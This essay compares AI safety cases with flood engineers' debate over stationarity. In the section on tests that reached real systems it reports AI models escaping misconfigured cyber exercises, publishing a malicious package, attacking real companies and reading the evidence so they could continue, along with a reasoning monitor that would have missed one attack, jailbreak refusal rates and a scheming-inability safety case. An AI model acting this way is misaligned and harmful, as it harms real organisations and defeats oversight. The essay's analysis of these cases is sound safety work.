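# AI safety cases for a changing deployment world: what flood engineering offers

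## What safety cases and flood design took for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to make roughly this kind of argument for their products, and they gather most of their evidence by testing the model before release. But conditions change after release, as users find new tasks for the model, programmers connect it to new tools, and attackers learn how it behaves. Flood engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. They size levees and dams from records of past floods, and a warming climate and changing land use have made those records a less reliable guide to future floods. Some of the methods they developed in response may suit AI.

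### Safety cases

Safety cases were formally introduced to the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries adopted them after accidents. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had long meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a string of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that following rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or a regulator uses the result to decide whether the system goes ahead.

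Every safety case has four parts. The claim states what "safe enough" means, the evidence is what the developer has measured or collected, the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the operating context sets out the conditions under which all of this holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch what these parts might look like for a large language model. In their sketch, the claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave. The context is that anyone with a free account can use the model, while a second AI system monitors for misuse. The sketch also allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and it requires a new safety case once improvement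 exceeds that allowance.

It is hard to establish whether safety cases make anything safer. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but critics in the older industries say they give false assurance. The more basic problem for AI is that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model, because nobody knows how to argue robustly that such a model is safe. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues admit this in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, although they work at the UK AI Security Institute, which has promoted the method. So far there are only templates, sketches and partial arguments.

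### Arguing that a model cannot do the dangerous thing

The simplest of these partial arguments is the inability argument, that the model could not cause the harm even with every safeguard removed. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an example for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then look for the easiest ways it could pose one. They reason that a model unable to help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. In one of these scenarios, the model lets a technically minded amateur find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice security specialist could.

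Nobody can test that directly, so the template substitutes capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden token. If the model does no better on them than the apprentice baseline, the developer infers that it cannot raise an amateur to apprentice level, and therefore that this route poses no unacceptable risk. These inferences depend on the exercises resembling real attacks, the list of routes being complete, and the testers having drawn out the best the model can do. Each of these claims needs its own support.

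Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 makes an argument of this kind. The dangerous ability, which the company calls CB-2, is standing in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had experts work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Reviewers reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, made order-of-magnitude scaling errors, and gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses.

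In another, less reassuring exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', which suggests that the model was already closing part of the expertise gap. Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty but concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. It still restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities.

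*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) predicts that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. Developers will then have to show that their safeguards would stop the model, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, or that the model would behave well even where it could do harm. At a lower threshold, which concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, Anthropic already treats its models as capable and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low.

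### Acceptance thresholds

CB-2 is an example of an acceptance threshold, which is the level of risk, or of a capability used as a proxy for risk, above which a system may not be deployed as it is. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can often add safeguards and try again. The choice of threshold is partly a question of values, because it depends on how much benefit people expect in exchange for the risk.

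The one-in-ten-million figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a threshold on risk itself. Goemans and colleagues chose not to use a number because they judged that nobody can yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI reliably, and that tying test scores to one would suggest false precision. A capability threshold is easier to test against, but it leaves open how much risk lies just below it, and it can also be vague. When Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have counted as reaching it.

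European law now bears on these choices through a voluntary code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models the EU's AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only that chapter. The Act's own obligations bind providers whether or not they sign, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those obligations since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

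### The 100-year flood

Flood engineers have long used numerical thresholds. The best known is the 100-year flood, the flood size that has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any given year. Its return period, 100 years, is one divided by that yearly chance, so a flood with a 2% yearly chance has a return period of 50 years. Return periods don't predict when floods will occur, and two 100-year floods can happen in consecutive years.

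To find out how big the 100-year flood is on a particular river, an engineer takes the highest flow from each year of the gauge record. Fifty years of measurements give fifty yearly peaks, and quite possibly none of them is as large as the flood in question. The engineer therefore fits a probability distribution to the peaks, a curve that gives the chance of every possible size, and reads the answer off its upper end. One common choice is the Gumbel distribution. It puts the chance that a year's peak stays below a flow x at

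exp(−exp(−(x − m)/s)),

where m is the most likely size of the yearly peak and s measures how widely the peaks spread. Setting this chance to 99% and solving for x gives m + 4.6s. On an imaginary river where m is 1,000 cubic metres per second and s is 250, the 100-year flood is 2,150 cubic metres per second. That becomes the design level, the flow that the levee has to hold.

People who live behind a levee stay for longer than a year, so the yearly chance needs converting. Call it p. The chance of getting through one year without such a flood is 1 − p. If p is the same every year, and a flood in one year has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one flood is whatever remains:

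1 − (1 − p)^n.

The 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, so the chance that it occurs at least once is about 26% over 30 years (1 − 0.99^30) and 63% over a century.

The formula uses a single p for all n years, so it assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities of events do not change over time. Floods can still vary widely from year to year, as long as the same curve describes every year. Under stationarity, a measurement from 1930 is as useful as one from last year, and a longer record always gives a better estimate.

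Suppose instead that the curve for the imaginary river shifts upward by 173 cubic metres per second, about 17% of the most likely yearly peak, and keeps its spread. The levee is the same height, but the yearly chance of a flow above 2,150 cubic metres per second has doubled from 1% to 2%, and the chance of at least one such flow in the following 30 years has risen from 26% to about 45%. An engineer with a long record, most of it from before the shift, would have trouble detecting the change.

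### The case against stationarity

P. C. D. Milly of the US Geological Survey and six co-authors declared stationarity dead in a two-page article in *Science* in February 2008. They defined stationarity as the idea that natural systems fluctuate within an unchanging envelope. Under this assumption, a quantity such as the yearly flood peak has a fixed probability distribution, or one that repeats with the seasons, and engineers can estimate it from the instrument record. Engineers knew their estimates contained errors but assumed that more observations or better statistics would reduce them. They were trained to assume stationarity and relied on it in daily practice, in a field that received more than $500 billion of investment a year worldwide.

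The article acknowledged that the assumption had never been strictly true. Dams, drainage works, altered channels and changes in land cover had always shifted flood risk, and the climate has slow natural swings. Planners could correct the record for known disturbances within a river basin, and they generally treated natural change as small enough to ignore. The article argued that human-made climate change meant the assumption could no longer be justified, because it was altering both the averages and the extremes of rainfall, evaporation and river flow. Warmer air holds and carries more water, which raises rainfall, and possibly flood risk, where moist air converges. Elsewhere, the subtropical dry zone was spreading towards the poles and reducing river flow.

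Milly et al. called the earlier objections to abandoning stationarity sensible, and accepted that three of them had been valid when they were raised. The water cycle had not yet demonstrably left its natural range, or the range that well-run infrastructure could handle. Engineers' existing allowances for short records also covered small changes in climate. Climate projections were not yet credible enough to design with.

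They argued that the main change by 2008 was in the third point. Climate models had reproduced past changes, and the worldwide pattern of trends in yearly streamflow matched what the models produced under human influence and was unlikely to have come from natural variation alone. The evidence on floods was thinner, and they acknowledged that attempts to detect a recent change in global flood frequency had given equivocal results. Their case for acting therefore rested more on how long structures last than on floods already recorded. A large water project begun in 2008 would stand for decades, and the changes projected for that period were large enough to push river flow outside its historical range. Planners also could not wait for stationarity to return, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and the oceans warm slowly, so warming would continue even under aggressive cuts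 in emissions.

As a replacement, they proposed nonstationary models, in which the probability distribution changes over time and includes an estimate of its uncertainty. Engineers would fit these models to instrument records, traces of much older floods and droughts, and projections from several climate models under several emission scenarios. The planning method could stay much the same. Since the 1960s, planners in the tradition of the Harvard Water Program had weighed costs, risks and benefits by testing proposed designs against long series of river flows, and they could test them against flows from the nonstationary models instead.

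The article also recommended more measurement. When hydrologists assumed stationarity, they occasionally moved their stream gauges to sample more places, since they took conditions to be fairly constant. In a changing world, a gauge is more useful if it stays in one place, because only an unbroken record shows the change. Other hydrologists have since disputed whether a changing climate justifies abandoning constant-rate models.

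### The same assumption in AI

In an AI safety case, the pre-release tests correspond to the gauge record and the acceptance threshold to the design level. The step from "the model failed these tests in August" to "the model is safe to use until the next review" needs the same assumption that Milly and colleagues criticised. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind made this step explicit for Gemini 2.5 Pro: if a model stays below an alert level in testing, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will also stay below the danger level. The reviewers were examining an argument that Gemini could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. They pointed out that situational awareness and some of the skills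 behind stealth make a product more useful, so the developer is working to add the abilities whose absence the argument relies on. River authorities, by contrast, do not try to increase flooding. Feakins and colleagues add that safety cases in older industries follow the system from design to decommissioning, whereas the AI versions concentrate on the moment of deployment. AI systems also change faster: a river basin changes over decades, while Mythos 5.2 came out within about ten weeks of Mythos 5.1. AI developers also have less direct measurements, since a gauge records actual floods, while results from a capture-the-flag exercise may or may not correlate with real attacks.

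In an example with invented numbers, a developer seeks approval for an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. At approval, the agent has a 0.1% chance per month of causing a severe incident, and the acceptance threshold is a 1% chance of at least one such incident per approval period. Goemans and colleagues' doubts about numerical thresholds would apply to any attempt to supply real numbers. A reviewer who assumes stationarity can use the flood formula with months in place of years. The total chance is 0.996% over ten months and 1.09% over eleven, so the reviewer approves the agent for ten months. But the agent's monthly chance of causing a severe incident doubles every four months. It reaches 0.2% after four months, 0.4% after eight and about 0.57% when the approval expires, nearly six times what the reviewer assumed.

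## List what the safety case assumes will stay the same

The reviewer of the hypothetical agent had the right figure for monthly risk on the day of approval, but was wrong to carry it forward for ten months without asking what had to stay the same for it to remain true. Reviewers can model a change, or use it to set a review date, only after someone has noticed that it could happen, so the first step is to list the assumptions.

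### Going through the case claim by claim

The reviewer takes the claims of the safety case in order and does the following for each one:

1. Write the claim next to the evidence for it, naming the test, the date and the result.
2. List everything the testers held fixed when they got that result, whether or not they meant to.
3. Record the value each of those things had on the day, such as a version number, a spending limit or a count of users.
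4. Note who can change it. The developer controls some of these things, customers control others, and a few are in the hands of rivals or criminals.
5. Estimate how far it can move before the evidence stops supporting the claim. If nobody knows, write that down.

People mostly overlook assumptions at step 2, so a checklist helps. Nine things are worth a line each under almost every claim: the model, its scaffold (the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts), inference compute (the computing it uses while working on a task), the users, the attackers, the number of copies running, the safeguards, the other AI systems available to people, and how closely the test matches the real setting.

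The cyber template from Goemans and colleagues uses a model's score on capture-the-flag exercises to infer how much the model could help an amateur. The score is for one version of the model, in one scaffold, with one limit on computing. The inference assumes that the amateur has a certain amount of skill and patience and can't combine the model with a better one from elsewhere. It also assumes that the exercises represent real networks with defences of a certain strength. The top claim refers only to "the model" and leaves these assumptions out.

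### The model, the scaffold and the computing budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack computer networks by running them on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site.

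AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. This version took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Both versions had the same name, so a safety case for "Mythos Preview" would have appeared to cover both.

AISI had meanwhile begun building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold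 for much longer.

An assumption about AI capability can become false within months. A developer who argued in April, on good evidence, that AI models could take over only small and weakly defended networks would have been wrong by mid-November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The result does not show what a member of the public could do with the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

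A new scaffold can change what a system does even if the model stays the same. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst when attempts affected by a software fault were excluded, and 14 points higher when they were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results went against that. A developer who tests a model in one scaffold has therefore measured only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a customer may soon build a better scaffold.

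Scores on safety tests are harder to interpret. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and inside three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers. Two scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than two points, but the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and merges the answers.

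Much of that drop may come from how it was measured. Splitting a question often stripped out its multiple-choice options, and Gringras found that switching between multiple choice and open answers could by itself move scores by about 5 to 20 points. The effect also varied by model. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Across the whole study, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But a safety case concerns one model in one scaffold, so a reviewer can't rely on that average. These benchmarks also measure fairly mild faults, and Gringras leaves open whether tests for catastrophic risks are as sensitive.

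Test results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for an attempt on The Last Ones, but had given some older models only 10 million. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so a serious attacker could easily outspend the testers.

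### Users, copies, attackers and safeguards

A model's user base can change within a week of release. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. It announced that over the following days it would open the model to everyone on four paid ChatGPT plans, and to programmers through its own interface and two cloud services. Any evidence OpenAI gathered from the first group would soon have come from a small minority of the model's users.

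The number of copies belongs on the list because risk figures often leave it out. Suppose the invented agent's 0.1% monthly chance of a severe incident covers all the copies customers run at approval. If customers double the number of copies, and the copies fail independently, the monthly chance rises to almost exactly 0.2%. Doubling the number every four months would produce all the growth in the example without any change in the agent.

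Real copies may not fail independently, since they share the same flaws. That makes several incidents at once more likely, although the chance of at least one rises more slowly than the number of copies. Price roughly indicates how many copies people can afford. Constantin reports that the median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same budget now buys about two and a half times as many attempts.

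Attackers benefit from falling prices too, and they can choose among models. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, which anyone can download, run and modify. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

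The best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned against using this gap to predict how soon open models will match the larger jumps of April 2026. The shrinking gap affects a safety case because, once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the developer's own model adds less to the total danger and restricting access to it protects people less.

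Developers often change safeguards with each release. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and found that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but the gap is large enough that a refusal rate measured on one model isn't evidence about the other. Each rate also covers only the jailbreaks that OpenAI included.

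### Tests that reached real systems

A mismatch between the test and the real setting can go unnoticed for months. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case, from January, and a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe.

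All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and it did so in four separate runs. Shared failures of this kind make copies of a model less than fully independent.

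Anthropic first thought the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, arguably with good reason. It changed its mind after rerunning the Mythos 5 attack from several points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

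A safety case that used these exercises would have rested on two false assumptions the testers had made, that they had sealed the environment and that their other tests would reveal misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning. It had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area.

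In Anthropic's simulated environment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic was wary of applying the figures to the real world. The company also checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the original incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it treated as true the model's conclusion that nothing was real.

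AISI had a similar problem with a connection it had left open on purpose, as was then its standard practice. According to AISI, the exercise compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

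A mismatch can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

The outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro applied similar scrutiny. DeepMind had argued that, to do severe harm, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It used tests of the two abilities to argue that Gemini fell short.

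*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework in which a case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked what the case covered, drew up its own model of the system, worked out routes to severe harm and weighed the evidence. Finally, it wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case fails to justify deployment.

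The reviewers could not tell what system the safety case covered. "AI model" could have meant the language model alone or the model with its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and filters. DeepMind also had not stated how many copies would run or how updating the model would affect the argument.

DeepMind described the environment in just as little detail. It wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail. It did not say which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight.

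That omission matters because the argument depends on oversight. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but estimates of the CrowdStrike damage are above it. If ordinary controls can fail this badly, a model might need much less stealth than DeepMind supposed, and the amount it needs will change whenever the controls do.

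DeepMind also limited the case to "immediate successors" of the model within four months. The reviewers objected that it had not tied this period to anything measurable. An estimate of how fast the relevant abilities grow would have helped. Such estimates exist for hacking, at least, though they are unstable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete was doubling every eight months, and had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Task length grows by about 41% in four months at the slower rate and by about 80% at the faster one. Stealth may grow at a different rate, but the four-month limit is hard to defend without an estimate of that rate.

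The most awkward assumption is that Gemini's successors will still lack abilities that DeepMind is working to add. The reviewers point out that stealth draws on creativity and planning, and that deception requires understanding what other people know and believe, which is useful even in an ordinary chatbot. They conclude that the case needs a further argument specifying what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

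They also noticed that one model's safety case can depend on how the previous model behaved. A model already in use could weaken the company's defences, or staff could come to rely on it too much, and the next model could then exploit either weakness.

Some of these criticisms may be too harsh. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard, that of a release decision. Some of the missing material may exist inside the company. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses. But their judgement of the evidence does not depend on what the case was for. They found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked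 the abilities that would matter in use.

### Writing each assumption as a condition of invalidity

A list of assumptions is of little use until someone has decided what counts as breaking them. Under Measure 7.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, companies that have signed the Safety and Security chapter must explain, in the report that accompanies a model, why they consider the risks acceptable. They must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The DeepMind reviewers ask for much the same, with limits stated in terms of model version, deployment setting and capability level.

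The developer writes such a condition by using the value recorded at step 3 and the tolerance estimated at step 5 to state the point beyond which the evidence no longer applies. The list for the hypothetical agent might look like this, with all numbers invented.

| What must stay the same | Who can change it | The case no longer holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | the developer deploys any checkpoint other than the tested one, even under the same name |
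| Scaffold and tools | Developer, customers | anyone gives the agent a tool that is missing from the tested list, or changes how the scaffold divides up tasks |
| Inference compute | Developer, customers | the limit for one task rises above the 100 million tokens used in testing |
| Users | Developer | access extends beyond the 200 approved organisations |
| Number of copies | Customers | more than 2,000 copies run at once |
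| Attackers | Outsiders | any known jailbreak works in more than 5% of attempts |
| Safeguards | Developer | anyone retrains, replaces or switches off a filter or monitor |
| Other AI systems | Rival developers | an open-weight model matches the agent on the tests behind the case |
| Match between test and use | Anyone | an incident or audit reveals a kind of situation that no test covered |

When one of these lines is crossed, the developer can no longer rely on the old evidence and has to produce more, even though the agent may not have become dangerous. Each line also needs a named person who would find out if it were crossed. That person may find out late if outsiders control the line. For example, a developer can count the copies of its own agent every hour, but it learns of a rival's model only when everyone else does.

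How strict to make each condition is a matter of judgement. The first condition in the table is easy to defend because it allows no change, but a developer that updates its model every few weeks would break it each time. A looser version might allow any checkpoint that scores within two points of the tested one. The developer would then have to show that risk cannot change much when the score changes by two points or less, and Gringras's results on scaffolds suggest that this will often be difficult.

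The last condition is the weakest because it may take effect only after something has gone wrong. Before July 2026, Anthropic could have written a careful condition for every change it foresaw and still have missed an exercise with an open internet connection and no permitted solution.

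## Decide whether to model the change or keep a constant rate

Once a reviewer knows what could change, they can build the change into the risk estimate. If an agent's risk has been rising, for example, they could draw a line through the past figures and extend it. Many hydrologists did this with floods, but others objected that it often made the estimates worse. These critics accepted that the world changes but doubted how much an engineer can learn about the change from a few decades of data.

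### The defence of stationarity

Nicholas Matalas of the US Geological Survey was among the earlier sceptics whom Milly and colleagues cited in 2008. In *Stochastic Hydrology in the Context of Climate Change* (1997), he argued that hydrologists could still do more useful work with stationary models, and he returned to the subject in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* (2012). Demetris Koutsoyiannis and Alberto Montanari made a more theoretical case in *Negligent Killing of Scientific Concepts* (2015).

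Koutsoyiannis and Montanari define stationarity as a property of a mathematical model, so an engineer can ask whether a stationary model describes a river well, but not whether the river itself is stationary. In a nonstationary model, the probability distribution is a known function of time, so an engineer who uses one for design must be able to say how the distribution will differ from today's in each future year. An engineer who can't do that should treat the change as part of the random variation in a stationary model.

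Random variation can include very slow swings. The British hydrologist Harold Hurst found that wet years on the Nile tend to cluster, as do dry years, sometimes for decades. Stationary models can reproduce this clustering. Someone who has only fifty years of records from such a river may mistake half of a slow swing for a lasting trend.

The effect on the statistics is large. If yearly values have standard deviation σ, the average of n years has a standard error of

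σ / n^(1 − H),

where H, the Hurst coefficient, measures how strongly the values cluster. Independent years have H = 0.5, which gives the familiar σ/√n. With H = 0.8 and fifty years of data, the error is σ/2.2, about what five independent years would give. A statistical test that treats all fifty years as independent will therefore find many trends that are only slow swings.

In *Stationarity Is Undead* (2015), Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby reworked published examples from three American rivers and added confidence intervals to the estimates. When engineers choose the shape of a trend by looking at the data, the choice adds error, which can cancel any gain in accuracy. A trend model also assumes that the trend will keep its shape for the whole life of the structure. Serinaldi and Kilsby concluded that engineers should extrapolate a trend only when they can identify a well-defined mechanism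 behind the change. Otherwise they should keep a stationary model and allow for its uncertainty, including slow swings.

A growing city shows why the mechanism matters. Floods on a stream get bigger as builders pave the land around it, because rain runs off concrete faster than off soil. Paving stops adding to the floods once little open land is left. A straight line fitted to floods from the building years would keep rising, but an engineer who knew the cause could check how much land was left to build on.

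*On Critiques of "Stationarity Is Dead: Whither Water Management?"* (2015), by Milly and colleagues, replied to their critics, tried to clear up misunderstandings and noted some points of agreement. The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. The 2008 article had rejected stationarity as the default assumption, which leaves room for using it where it fits. It had also offered human-made climate change as a cause.

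Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether climate models describe that cause well enough for a single river. *On the Credibility of Climate Predictions* (2008), by Koutsoyiannis and colleagues, compared climate models with more than a century of temperature and rainfall records from eight places and found that the models performed poorly. The 2008 article in *Science* itself warned that a model with grid squares hundreds of kilometres wide would not serve local planners well.

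Finding a trend is also easier than explaining it. Slater et al. review nonstationary weather and water extremes and report that researchers have widely detected trends in intense rainfall, floods, droughts and heatwaves. Trends in strong winds and storms are less certain and hard to attribute to human influence.

### What a trend line costs

The imaginary river from the first section shows how extra parameters widen the error. Its yearly peaks have a standard deviation of about 321 cubic metres per second. Suppose an engineer has fifty years of independent peaks and wants to estimate the average yearly peak thirty years from now. They could use the average of the whole record, fit a trend line and use its value in the final year, or extend the line by thirty years. If the true average rises by b cubic metres per second each year, these estimates have the following errors.

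| Estimate | Random error (m³/s) | Error from missing part of the rise (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: average of all fifty years | 45 | 54.5 × b |
| Updated constant: the line's value in the final year | 89 | 30 × b |
| Trend: the line extended by thirty years | 177 | none, if the rise continues |

The extended line has nearly four times the random error of the constant. Its error of 177 is about as large as the shift of 173 that doubled the yearly chance of a flood over the levee, so an engineer using the line could easily get that chance wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

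The best estimate is the one with the smallest total when the two kinds of error are squared and added. If the rise is slower than about 1.7 cubic metres per second a year, the plain constant does best, even though it ignores a real trend. Between 1.7 and 5.1, the updated constant does best. The extended line does best only above 5.1, a rise of about 250 cubic metres per second over the fifty-year record, or a quarter of the most likely yearly peak. This comparison favours the extended line because it assumes that the rise is perfectly straight and will continue. If the rise stops when the record ends, the updated constant always does better than the extended line.

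### A test on 1,250 flood records

Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, made this comparison on real rivers. They split each of 1,250 records of yearly flood peaks from the United States in half, fitted their models to the first half, and checked the predictions against the second. Checking against separate data matters because a model with a trend can nearly always fit the old data at least as well as one without, so its fit is not evidence that it predicts better.

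All the models used the log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard curve in American flood work. One model kept the curve's parameters constant, and another let them change over time. Luke and colleagues made two sets of predictions with the changing model. For the first, they extended the trend through the second half of the record. For the second, they froze the parameters at their values at the end of the first half, which gives an updated constant.

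The plain constant model gave the best predictions overall, and the extended trend rarely did. But where people had physically changed the river basin during the first half of the record, the updated constant was strongly preferable to both. Luke and colleagues recommend the updated constant for estimating current flood risk in such basins. *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* supports a similar approach, splitting a record at a single shift.

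This is good evidence against extending trends by default, but it doesn't rule out trend models everywhere. An overall result can hide individual rivers with a steady, well-understood trend. The test also covers past decades, and faster climate change could make trend models more useful than they have been.

Some evidence supports modelling the change. *Nonstationary models help better predict floods, says group* (Envirotec, 2023) describes a study in the *Journal of Hydrology* whose researchers say their method predicts flood frequency more reliably because it accounts for changing conditions. Envirotec says conventional methods often leave out conditions such as climate change, river regulation and land cover. If the improvement comes from measuring such causes, it is compatible with Luke and colleagues' finding, because their trend model used only the passage of time.

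Sharma, Ghimire and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates*, tied floods to a measured cause. They modelled yearly peak water levels at nine river stations in Nepal and let the centre of the distribution move with the Indian Ocean Dipole, a difference in sea-surface temperature between the western and eastern Indian Ocean that affects rainfall in South Asia. Uncertainty about the parameter values affected the estimates more than the choice between a constant and a changing model did, so better data might have helped more than a better choice of model. Such a model also can't predict floods ten years ahead unless someone can predict the dipole that far ahead.

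Hydrologists still use stationary models in new work. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (Cheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large floods and insurance losses could become over a planning period in Texas and Florida, and assumes approximate stationarity over the years it studies.

### What the American guideline advises

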